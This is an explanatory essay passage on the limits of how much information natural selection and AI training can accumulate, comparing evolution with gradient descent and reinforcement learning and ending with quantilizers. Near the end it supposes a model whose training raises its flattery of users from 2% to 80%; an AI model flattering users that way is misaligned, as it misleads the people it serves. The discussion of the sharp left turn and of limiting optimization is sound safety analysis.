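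The path also included harmful mutations. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and roughly halved the program's fitness. Only two programs ever had this damaged version, but one of their offspring gained the mutation that completed EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU stopped working, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation at this stage. Cumulative selection can therefore get past a single harmful mutation if the next mutation needed comes before the damaged line dies out, though a long series of harmful mutations would be far less likely to succeed.

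One objection is that Lenski and colleagues made success likely by rewarding functions that happened to be useful for building EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. Their reply is sound, but the experiment can't show whether such simpler functions existed for any particular organ.

The experiment also doesn't test weak selection. Even the smallest reward doubled a program's computing time, an advantage about a hundred times larger than the 1% often used in discussions of natural selection. With much smaller rewards, chance would have eliminated many more of the programs that discovered a simple function. The failure of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU applies more generally. EQU earned the largest reward in the experiment, but that reward could not affect selection until a program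 performed the whole function.

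## How much information selection can build up and keep

Lenski's bacteria and the Illinois maize show that selection can keep producing gains for a long time, but not how much information it could build up or preserve in principle. Theorists have tried to calculate this in bits. Worden put the limit at a few bits per generation for a whole species, and Yudkowsky used a similar figure in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to calculate a maximum size for the useful part of the genome. Later calculations give far higher limits, mainly because they allow for sex and for very weak selection on many genes at once.

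### MacKay's model with and without sex

In MacKay's model, which he repeated in a 2003 textbook, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed.

If the bits start at random, individuals have G/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that is a mean of 50 million good bits and a standard deviation of 5,000. The fitter half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection adds about 4,000 good bits in the first generation. Sex then mixes the survivors' genomes and restores most of the variety that selection removed, which lets the next generation gain about as much again. The gain per generation is therefore on the order of √G.

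Without sex, new variety has to come from mutation. Suppose 75% of the bits are already good and mutation flips 100 bits in each offspring. On average, 75 of the flips spoil a good bit and 25 repair a bad one, for a net loss of 50. Offspring typically differ from the average by about a dozen good bits, so choosing the better half recovers only about ten. Fewer mutations do less damage but also leave less variation for selection to act on. MacKay's abstract, which Worden quotes, puts the best rate without sex at roughly one bit per generation.

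Half of all offspring die in every generation of this model, so selection on individuals is severe, but selection on each gene is very weak. In a genome of 10^8 bits, one good bit makes so little difference to an individual's total that its selection coefficient, s, is only about 0.00016. The population still gains thousands of bits per generation because it improves a very large number of genes in parallel.

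### Worden's reply

Worden's objection that real fitness is not a sum applies mainly to parts that are useless on their own. He also argued that MacKay's rate would allow a complicated new trait, such as a 40-bit sense organ, to evolve in a single generation, and he could not think of a way this could happen.

In MacKay's model, the 4,000 extra good bits are scattered across the entire genome, so after one generation each bit is good with probability 0.50004 instead of 0.5. The chance that 40 particular bits are all good rises by only about 0.3% of its tiny original value.

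The two men disagree partly because they count information differently. MacKay counted good bits. Measured by KL divergence, the first generation gains only about half a bit. But for small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a hundred generations of the same selection produce about 4,600 bits. In a very large population, nearly all 10^8 bits would be good after roughly 20,000 generations, so the long-run average is several thousand bits per generation by either measure. MacKay's high rate is therefore correct for his model, but it describes the slow improvement of a whole genome rather than the sudden appearance of an organ.

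Worden's own proof applies more narrowly than he thought. He measured how unevenly a population is distributed among all possible genotypes. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, points out that drift, the random change in how common genotypes are, increases this quantity by itself in a finite population, because all its members eventually descend from a few ancestors and resemble them. Worden's bound holds when there is no drift and no recombination, the reshuffling of genes during sexual reproduction.

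### Holding information against mutation

A species may also gain information quickly and lose it again to copying errors. To find out how much information a species can hold, Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagined a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. For many generations, Alice chooses which flies breed, and then she releases the last generation. Her friend Bob catches one of them, reads its genome and works out the message. The amount of information Alice can send this way measures how much selection can store in one animal's genome.

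In Watkins's model, the genome has L bits, and mutation flips each bit with probability u. Alice breeds from the half of the flies that best match the ideal genome she has in mind. If more than half of the offspring escape mutation, she can keep the whole population identical to that ideal. This requires L to be less than ln(2)/u, a version of Eigen's error threshold. At u = 0.001, the limit is 693 bits.

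A much longer genome can hold far more, even though Alice can't keep most of it accurate. Let p be the fraction of bits that match her ideal. Mutation lowers p by 2u(p − ½) per generation. Selection raises it by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of p between flies is √(p(1 − p)/L). The population settles where the two are equal:

2u(p − ½) = 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/L).

For u = 0.001 and a genome of a million bits, p is about 0.685, so each bit is right 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Any one bit reveals very little about the message, but together they hold about 100,000 bits of information. As the genome gets longer, the total approaches about 0.11/u², or 115,000 bits, which is more than 160 times what the short, accurate genome could hold. Wei Dai's version of Yudkowsky's simulation had produced the same dependence on 1/u².

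The population needs more than about 1/(4u) members, or 250 in this example. The result depends heavily on sexual reproduction. Without it, selection can maintain an amount of information on the order of log(N)/u, where N is the population size. By the same approximations, an asexual population would need about 10^34 members to hold as much information as the sexual one.

Watkins compared these genomes to error-correcting codes, which spread a message over many symbols so that no single error matters. The genes for basic cell machinery can't work this way because they have to be almost exactly right, so their total length is still limited to around 1/u. Watkins thought that the control of gene activity and embryonic development might tolerate a looser code, and that large genomes full of apparent junk might contain one. He didn't know whether such codes would evolve or remain stable if they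 did, so his result shows only how much a favourable genetic system could store.

### A general bound on the rate of gain

MacKay's and Watkins's models both assume that each bit contributes separately to fitness. Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that holds regardless of how genes affect fitness. They compare two versions of the same population, one with selection and one with only mutation, drift and recombination. They define the information at any time as the KL divergence between the probability distributions over the two versions' possible states.

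They also needed a measure of how much selection is taking place. If x is the frequency of a genotype and w is its fitness divided by the population average, the cost of selection is

C = Σ x × w × log₂(w),

added up over all genotypes. C is zero if everyone has the same fitness. If half the population breeds equally and the other half doesn't breed at all, w is 2 for the breeders and C is one bit. For small differences in fitness, C is close to V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance in relative fitness. If fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, V is 0.01 and C is about 0.007 bits.

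The bound on the information gained in one generation is

ΔD ≤ k × N × ⟨C⟩.

Here ⟨C⟩ is the expected cost in that generation. k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on both parents.

The bound follows from how one generation produces the next. Without selection, every individual is equally likely to be drawn as a parent, but selection makes fitter individuals more likely to be drawn. C is the KL divergence between the distributions for drawing one parent with and without selection. A new generation of N offspring takes N independent draws if reproduction is asexual and 2N if it is sexual. The KL divergences of independent draws add up, so the total is kNC. Mutation and recombination then act in the same way whether or not selection influenced the draws, so they can weaken the effect of selection but can't increase it. The same bound applies to the total gain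 in individual genotypes and traits, because selection can affect these only by changing the population as a whole.

If half of all candidates fail to breed, Worden's reasoning allows a gain of at most one bit per generation. The new bound allows up to 20,000 bits per generation in a sexual population of 10,000.

The bound depends on C for the whole population, not on the strength of selection on any one gene. If genes act independently, their contributions to the variance in fitness add up, each in proportion to s². A hundred genes with s = 0.001 therefore produce the same C as one gene with s = 0.01 at the same frequency. Weak selection per gene slows the spread of each variant, but it doesn't by itself set a low limit on how much information the whole genome can gain per generation.

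### Why weak selection gains more per unit of cost

Selection reaches the bound only under favourable conditions, because it affects the path a population takes as well as where the population ends up. Hledík and colleagues show that the total effect of selection on a population's history is exactly the sum of the information in the final state and the effect on the path the population took to get there. The effect on the path has no lasting value.

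Suppose selection is as strong as it can be, so that only one individual in an asexual population of 10,000 breeds, and that individual carries a new variant. The variant takes over in a single generation. Without selection, its chance of ever taking over was one in 10,000, so the gain is log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. The cost C is also 13.3 bits, so selection gained one bit per unit of cost. The general bound allows up to 133,000 bits for the same cost. Nearly all of selection's effect was to speed up the takeover, since a neutral variant that succeeds normally takes about 20,000 generations.

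For ordinary selection, the final information depends only on P, the chance that the variant eventually becomes fixed:

D = P log₂(NP) + (1 − P) log₂(N(1 − P)/(N − 1)).

When s is small, the total cost from the variant's appearance to its fixation or loss is about s × (P − 1/N)/(2 ln 2). Kimura's formula supplies P, and for a population of 10,000 the results are:

| Selection on a new variant | Information gained (bits) | Total cost | Bits per unit of cost |
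|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 9.5 × 10^−9 | 9,500 |
| s = 0.001 | 0.0059 | 1.4 × 10^−6 | 4,300 |
| s = 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.4 × 10^−4 | 870 |
| Only the carrier breeds | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1 |

As selection gets weaker, the number of bits gained per unit of cost approaches N, here 10,000. But weaker selection needs many more mutations to accumulate one bit, about 11,000 new mutations with s = 0.0001 compared with about eight with s = 0.01. A species with few useful mutations available will therefore gain more information if selection on them is strong. Weak selection has the advantage when a great many genes can vary and differences in fitness between individuals are the limiting factor.

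Strong selection is also wasteful late in a variant's spread, when the variant is already common and unlikely to disappear. Hledík and colleagues calculated that a variant could have the same chance of success with considerably less selection overall if selection weakened as the variant became common. A breeder could follow that schedule, but there is no reason to expect natural selection to do so.

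### A thousand genes below the drift barrier

Weak selection is also the cheaper way to preserve information. Take a gene with two variants, where mutation changes either one into the other at rate u. With very weak selection, the favoured variant's average frequency is higher than 50% by about Ns/2. This represents about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits, and keeping it there costs about Nus²/(2 ln 2) per generation. Both quantities are proportional to s², so s cancels out when one is divided by the other. Weak selection can therefore maintain

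N/u bits per unit of cost,

or slightly less when mutation is common enough to keep both variants in the population. Strong selection, which removes every harmful mutation as soon as it appears, maintains only about ln(2)/u. The dependence on 1/u is the same as in Eigen's error threshold, and weak selection does better by a factor of roughly N.

One such gene is nearly useless, since the worse variant is almost as common as the better one. To test many such genes together, Hledík and colleagues simulated a sexual population of 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining genes. Each favoured variant raised fitness by 1%, and the mutation rate was 0.0005 per gene. The drift barrier for 40 individuals is s = 0.025, so selection on every gene was below it (Ns = 0.4). The simulation started from random genomes and ran for about 200,000 generations, long enough to measure the balance between selection,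 mutation and drift.

The population maintained 88 bits of information about the trait, which was the number of favoured variants an individual carried. Spread over 1,000 genes, that is only 0.088 bits per gene, which corresponds to having the favoured variant about 67% of the time. An average individual therefore had about 670 favoured variants. Without selection, the average would be 500 with a standard deviation of 16, so selection kept the population about 11 standard deviations above it. The chance that a random genome would have at least 670 favoured variants is less than one in 10^25.

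The amount of selection was only 0.0012 bits per generation, which means that an individual's fitness typically differed from the average by about 4%. Selection maintained about 71,000 bits of information for each bit per generation of selection, close to the theoretical maximum of 74,000 for this population. If selection had been strong on every gene, the figure would have been about 1,400.

The drift barrier therefore limits single genes, not the traits they build together. Selection couldn't fix the better variant of any particular gene, but the trait could still improve because it depended only on how many genes had the better variant. Weak selection did limit how far the trait improved. The population stopped at about 670 favoured variants out of a possible 1,000, and more time would not have raised the average. Stronger selection on the same genes, or the same weak selection on more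 genes, could have raised it further. Ten thousand genes of this kind would maintain about 880 bits if they evolved independently.

### A tenth of the human genome

Hledík and colleagues used the bound to estimate how fast information could accumulate in humans. The genome can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits, and they asked how long it would take to fill a tenth of it. For an effective population of 10,000, two parents per child and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, the bound is

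2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

At that rate, 6 × 10^8 bits would take a million generations. The older reasoning would allow only 0.03 bits per generation with the same strength of selection, so it would take 20 billion generations, about 200 times as many as Worden estimated for the whole history of animal brains.

They doubt that this actually happened. Selection on some genes was probably strong, and strong selection has a higher cost per bit. The ancient DNA results support this, because a variant with the median advantage that Akbari and colleagues measured, about 0.43%, would gain less than a fifth of the maximum information per unit of cost. Selection also changes direction, as it did with the immune gene TYK2, and it then has a cost in both periods even though the second undoes much of what the first achieved. Selection has a cost even in a population that has stopped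 changing, because it must keep removing new harmful mutations.

The theoretical limit on preserving information is higher still. With 10,000 people and one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, N/u is 10^12 bits per unit of cost. A cost of 0.03 could then maintain several times more information than the genome has room for, so something else must set the real limit. Hledík and colleagues think more work is needed to determine how much information a real genome contains. Less than 15% of human DNA shows detectable selection, and they suggest that some of the rest could hold a useful amount of information about traits that depend on many genes. This would be hard to confirm, because selection on each letter would be too weak to detect.

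### Linkage, asexual populations and gene interactions

The figure of N/u is for genes that evolve almost independently. In a finite population, though, a good variant may happen to be in an individual with many bad ones and disappear along with them. Hledík and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 10,000 genes. When the genes recombined freely, the population maintained about as much information as independent genes would, up to a selection strength of around 0.1 bits per generation. At that strength, fitness has a standard deviation of nearly 40%. Under stronger selection, the genes increasingly interfered with each other. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection, because it removed useful variation throughout the genome.

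When the researchers switched off recombination, the population maintained less information at every cost of selection. Real sexual species fall between these two cases, because genes close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together. Bacteria that rarely exchange genes are closer to the asexual case. For them, the older limits still roughly hold, and weakening selection on each gene does not avoid the limit of about log(N)/u.

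Interactions between genes can lower the limit on how much selection can build. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) compares two extremes in a standard model. A population starts from a random genome of five million DNA letters and accepts single-letter improvements until none remain. If the letters don't interact, the population reaches the best possible genome after changing about three-quarters of its letters. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, it stops after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, where L is the genome's length, which is about 17 for five million letters.

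Selection has altered only about one letter in 300,000 of that second genome, and the rest are as random as they were at the start. But any further single change would be harmful, so selection now preserves every letter. Counting two bits for each preserved letter would give ten million bits of information. The amount of DNA that selection preserves can therefore greatly overstate how much selection has built.

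Real organisms fall between these extremes. Lenski's bacteria have genomes of roughly this length and were still gaining fitness after 60,000 generations, which suggests that their genes interact much less than in the second case. Where interactions are strong, changing the strength of selection doesn't solve the problem, because no single mutation helps. Sex is also less useful there. It speeds up adaptation when a variant is good in almost any genome, but it can slow adaptation when variants are useful only together, because it keeps separating them.

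## How far training a neural network resembles natural selection

The limits on what selection can build were worked out for populations of living things. A neural network in training doesn't reproduce or die, and an algorithm calculates how to change each weight instead of relying on chance mutations. Evolution can therefore indicate how much AI training can ultimately achieve only if both processes accumulate small improvements in much the same way, though they could differ in many other respects.

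### Natural selection as gradient ascent

Most training uses gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model is doing, and the gradient lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. The algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss falls by 2 per unit increase in weight A and rises by 1 per unit increase in weight B, a learning rate of 0.01 adds 0.02 to A and subtracts 0.01 from B. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of training examples, so each step is partly noise.

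In the 1970s the geneticist Russell Lande published a similar equation for evolution:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of a population's average traits, W̄ is its average fitness, and G contains the genetic variances and covariances of the traits. ∇ ln W̄ is the direction of change in the average traits that raises average fitness fastest. Grimmer (2026) points out in *Direct From Darwin* that this is literally gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. The equation assumes that traits follow a normal distribution and that a trait's effect on fitness doesn't depend on how common the trait is.

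G acts as a learning rate that can differ greatly between directions. In the earlier example of a genetic trade-off between egg size and egg number, selection for more and larger eggs moved egg size by only 0.016 standard deviations per generation. Equally strong selection for larger but fewer eggs would move it by 0.144, nine times as fast. Basic gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction, but more advanced methods adjust it by direction.

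### Random mutation of a single network

Lande's equation describes the average of a large population. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, found a link using only one network and a procedure that never calculates a gradient. At each step, the procedure adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. It keeps the mutated network if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is.

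About half of all tiny mutations lower the loss, and the procedure keeps all of these. It also keeps most of the harmful ones, but it is more likely to reject a mutation that does more harm. The average change in a weight therefore points downhill:

average change = −(βσ²/2) × slope.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise of about σ per step. Suppose σ is 0.01, β is 10 and the loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in a weight. Selection moves that weight by an average of 0.0005 per step, and the noise is twenty times as large. The two effects are equal after 400 steps. After 10,000 steps on the same slope, selection has moved the weight by 5, while noise has typically moved it by 1. Selection overtakes genetic drift in the same way.

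If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step is about 0.4σ downhill, however steep the slope is. A random change to n weights has a total length of about σ√n, so the downhill part is about 4% of the mutation's length in a network with 90 weights and about 0.001% in one with a billion. Calculating the gradient avoids wasting the rest.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this strict version on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs varied, but the average of 1,000 runs followed the matching form of gradient descent. The match is exact only when mutations are vanishingly small. The rule for keeping mutations comes from physics, so Grimmer considers the result useful to engineers but not to evolutionary biologists. He credits Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) with linking SGD to a model that biologists use.

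### Whether the two processes are equivalent

Some people call natural selection mathematically equivalent to SGD under simplifying assumptions. In the simplest version of the argument, a parent splits into a perfect copy and a mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and what counts as fit never changes. On average, the surviving mutations then point in the direction that increases fitness fastest. A similar result holds for a sexual population if every mutation eventually spreads to all members or dies out, and if no mutation changes how much the others affect fitness.

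Critics object to the word "equivalent". In SGD the programmer sets the learning rate, whereas in the mutation model it depends on how steep the slope is. SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples, so an unusual batch may push two related weights up together, while the mutation model changes each weight independently. The proof also doesn't apply to fairly large steps, and much of SGD's practical success comes from working well with them.

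The result may also have been inevitable, because if mutations have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, the average step can only follow the gradient. Almost any method of local improvement would then count as gradient descent, although some methods are much faster than others and reach different solutions. Defenders of the argument doubt that these differences matter for most conclusions people draw from it. They add that a more realistic model of evolution, with a varying environment, could produce correlated noise as well.

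Small steps add up to a large change if each starts from the result of the last and they keep favouring the same direction. All the methods in the dispute meet both conditions, although the critics are right that training and natural selection aren't equivalent. The differences in step size and noise matter more for predicting how fast a network will learn and which solution it will find.

### Three more general accounts

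Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes natural selection and most learning algorithms with one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The change in the parameters (Δθ) depends on the slope of performance (f), a scaling factor (M), a bias such as momentum from earlier steps (b) and random noise (ξ). In natural selection, M is the variance of a trait and f is the slope of fitness against that trait. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and a relative fitness of 0.99, and the other half has a value of 2 and a fitness of 1.01. The variance is 0.25 and the slope is 0.02, so selection raises the average trait value by their product, 0.005. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), M is the learning rate. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts M for each weight and adds momentum.

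Frank's equation assumes almost nothing, because it only divides change into parts, and he says it isn't an empirical hypothesis. It can't show that training will behave like evolution in any particular respect, but it helps identify where the two differ.

Grimmer applies a stricter standard and asks which algorithms could be faithful simulations of an evolving population. He assumes that the population is asexual and that its genes vary continuously. He divides it into lineages that climb the fitness gradient, each with its own genetic variance V as the learning rate. For the lineages to add up to the whole population, each also needs random drift with a variance of approximately

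W = μ² − (change in V),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds per generation. Once a programmer adds this noise, SGD and several more advanced methods become simulations of evolution. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term.

Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, so it doesn't meet Grimmer's standard. His link also covers only asexual evolution, while the highest limits on how much information selection can gain and keep depend on sex, which separates good genes from bad ones in the same genome. Gradient descent gets a similar benefit by calculating a separate slope for each weight, so it can make a useful change to one weight without accepting a harmful change to another.

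Arthur asks only whether SGD meets his three conditions for cumulative selection, and he concludes that it does. Random batches make the weights vary. Good weight values last longer than poor ones because the gradient is smaller near a good solution. The learning rate keeps variation below the error threshold. The size of the learning rate matters. For example, if the slope of the loss for a single weight equals the weight's distance from its best value, a learning rate of 0.1 removes 10% of the remaining distance at each step, but a rate of 2.1 overshoots and leaves the weight 10% further away on the other side.

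Variation is the weakest part of Arthur's comparison, because SGD calculates a direction of improvement instead of trying random changes and keeping the good ones. This makes training less like natural selection but better at accumulating improvements, because it wastes less of each step.

### Language models that improve by mutation

Researchers can also train language models by mutation. In a method called an evolution strategy, an algorithm makes several copies of a model, changes each copy's weights at random and scores the copies on a task. It then adjusts the original model's weights by an average of the random changes, weighted by their scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong performance from this method on models with billions of weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that 30 copies per round were enough, although researchers had long assumed the method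 needed thousands.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) examined two language models learning to solve puzzles and a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits. For nearly all of training, the mutated copies performed worse than the model they came from, yet that model kept improving. This is probably because each copy's changes were mostly harmful but included a small useful part. When the algorithm averages the changes, the harmful parts largely cancel and the useful parts add up.

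These models had already been pretrained to predict text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining by mutation requires large populations. The success of small populations in later training is therefore weak evidence of how easily mutation could build a language model from scratch.

### The case against the analogy

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, while evolution shapes a brain that then learns during an animal's life. Most of that learning disappears when the animal dies, whereas AI training keeps the result of every step. At two updates per second, a human brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, the time in which evolution takes a single step.

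Pope uses this difference to reject the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable across many areas, as humans did, and that the methods meant to keep them safe will fail at the same time. Pope thinks humans advanced suddenly because culture let each generation pass on some of what it had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI training does not discard learning on a comparable scale. Pope also denies that humans' lack of interest in maximising their number of descendants is evidence that AI systems will develop unintended goals.

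These arguments are compatible with accumulation. Pope's account of human progress depends on it, since culture became powerful once learning could build up across generations. But his argument shows that a training update is a poor equivalent of a generation. A genetic change affects behaviour indirectly, through development and learning, so a thousand updates might change behaviour much more than a thousand generations.

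Researchers disagree about how directly evolution shapes behaviour. In the 2023 discussion *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Steven Byrnes largely agrees that evolution produces a learning algorithm. He contrasts this with the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker and others that learning within a lifetime plays a smaller role. If Pinker's view is right, evolution shapes behaviour more directly, and training a neural network resembles it more closely.

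Other critics think selective breeding is a better comparison. Developers choose the training data and the behaviour they reward, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. This comparison is often meant to reassure, because breeding has made dogs much friendlier to people than wolves are. But it also strengthens the case that small changes can add up to large ones during training. Natural selection often changes direction, but the Illinois maize breeders kept selecting in the same direction for a century. An AI scorer that rewards the same thing for thousands of updates also applies consistent pressure, and gradient descent doesn't have to wait for useful variants to appear.

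### About one bit per episode

A model can learn what a scorer rewards only from the feedback it receives during training. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning searches for answers or actions that score highly, and each attempt, called an episode, may be thousands of tokens long and receive only one score at the end. *Iterative RandOpt* distinguishes this search among a model's outputs from the search among mutated copies of its weights.

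John Schulman explains in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) why such an episode supplies about one bit. A standard method called policy gradient calculates an update as

update = S × A.

S is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts. S depends on the model and its answer but not on the score, so only A contains new information about what the scorer rewards. If A can take B different values, it supplies at most log₂(B) bits, which is roughly one bit for a score of right or wrong.

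An episode often supplies less than one bit, because its result carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. The one-bit limit is specific to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that learned to predict the consequences of its actions could extract more information from each episode.

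In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At no more than one bit per attempt, this supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million attempts, or episodes, so by the same estimate all of its reinforcement learning supplied less than a megabyte of information. Each update used 512 episodes and could therefore supply up to 512 bits. This limit grows with the number of episodes per update, just as the limit for evolution grows with the number of parents selected in a generation.

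*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information a model can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that pretraining supplies up to 16 bits per token at first and about three later, while reinforcement learning supplies less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning problems and perhaps less than one per million on the longest tasks. He cautions that these are upper limits, that scores for partial success could supply more, and that some information is far more useful than other information. His best guess is that reinforcement learning greatly improves performance on the tasks it targets but brings less general improvement than pretraining.

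Even if training can provide only a little information, it can change behaviour a lot, because a single bit can decide between two very different policies if the model is already capable of both.

### Training with 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small an update can be and still improve a model. They froze the 7.6 billion weights of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a correction controlled by 13 adjustable numbers. Each number set the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes to the network. The 13 numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

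Reinforcement learning on these 13 numbers raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

Some of the gain on GSM8K may not reflect better mathematics. In a second set of results, the same untrained model scored 88.2%, so the exact form of the test evidently made a large difference. But the second set also shows substantial gains on harder problems, including those from two American competitions, AMC and AIME:

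| Numbers trained | GSM8K | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 54.5% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 57.5% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 91.7% | 62.5% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training just 13 numbers produced, on average, about two-thirds of the improvement that came from training every weight. The 13 numbers take up only 208 bits in total, but each one alters many weights at once, so the total change to the weights need not be small.

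With this approach, larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach similar performance, possibly because Qwen models had seen similar problems during pretraining. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge, so training may mainly have changed its style, for example by making it write longer answers.

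### Why so little information can be enough

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge offers a more general explanation, which he calls speculative. A score for success supplies very few bits, but all of them concern the task, whereas most of the many bits supplied by pretraining concern details of the text that have little to do with any particular task. Morris and colleagues add that repeated sampling strengthens the useful signal, because features that help an answer succeed keep pushing the weights in the same direction while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

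Millidge points out that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps. He also says it outperforms supervised training on a model's own successful answers, even though supervised training gives feedback on every token. The evidence for this second claim is mixed, because *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that such imitation methods are sometimes surprisingly competitive.

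In Millidge's account, noise also limits how far pretraining can refine a model. Once the useful part of the gradient is small compared with the noise, the weights change randomly and the model stops improving. A lower learning rate or a larger batch reduces the effect of the noise, and the loss then falls quickly before levelling off again. This resembles the drift barrier in evolution, where a larger population lets selection act on smaller advantages.

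Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning supplies too little information to teach a language from scratch. It works when the pretrained model needs only a few bits of change to succeed. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers often train the model on examples similar to the behaviour they want, a stage called mid-training. This raises the initial success rate, so more of the later episodes supply useful information.

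### Old abilities and new ones

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this dependence on pretraining further, arguing that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that a higher score can't show whether training created an ability or only made it easier to draw out, because the score would rise in either case.

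Researchers often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 80% makes it far more useful but barely changes its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. As *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* recounts, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning often improves success with few attempts without extending what a model can solve with many. Two other groups, which used either prolonged training or tasks that require a model to combine skills, reported behaviour that the base model didn't produce even with extensive sampling.

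Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can achieve depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them successfully, combining them is the main obstacle. If it lacks the skills, it has to acquire them first. Qu explored this framework using artificial tasks and three small language models.

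Because training accumulates small improvements, there is no sharp line between strengthening an old ability and creating a new one. Suppose a solution requires 50 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would succeed about once in 10^15 attempts, so in practice sampling would never produce a full solution. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will solve about 8% of the full problems. The base model could already perform every step, but it would almost never get all 50 right in one attempt. The digital organisms that evolved EQU likewise depended on rewards for simpler functions.

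Training can strongly optimize a flawed score even when it only draws out existing behaviour. Suppose a base model flatters the user in 2% of its answers, and raters consistently prefer those answers. Raising that share to 80% requires no new ability and only about 3.8 bits of KL divergence per answer.

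## Whether small training updates keep the total optimization weak

Developers who don't fully trust their scoring procedure have good reason to limit how hard they optimize for its scores. They can have the system choose at random among good options, penalize it for moving away from a trusted model, or stop training early. The guarantees these methods provide depend on whether developers measure change from a fixed starting point or from the end of the last round.

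### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the best options instead of always taking the very best one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in 2015. It starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks these actions by a score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. In the human example, setting q = 0.1 means drawing from the best-scoring tenth of the distribution.

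Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the score ranks the most harmful actions highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limit as ten times the expected harm of the base distribution for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. It also states that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores better.

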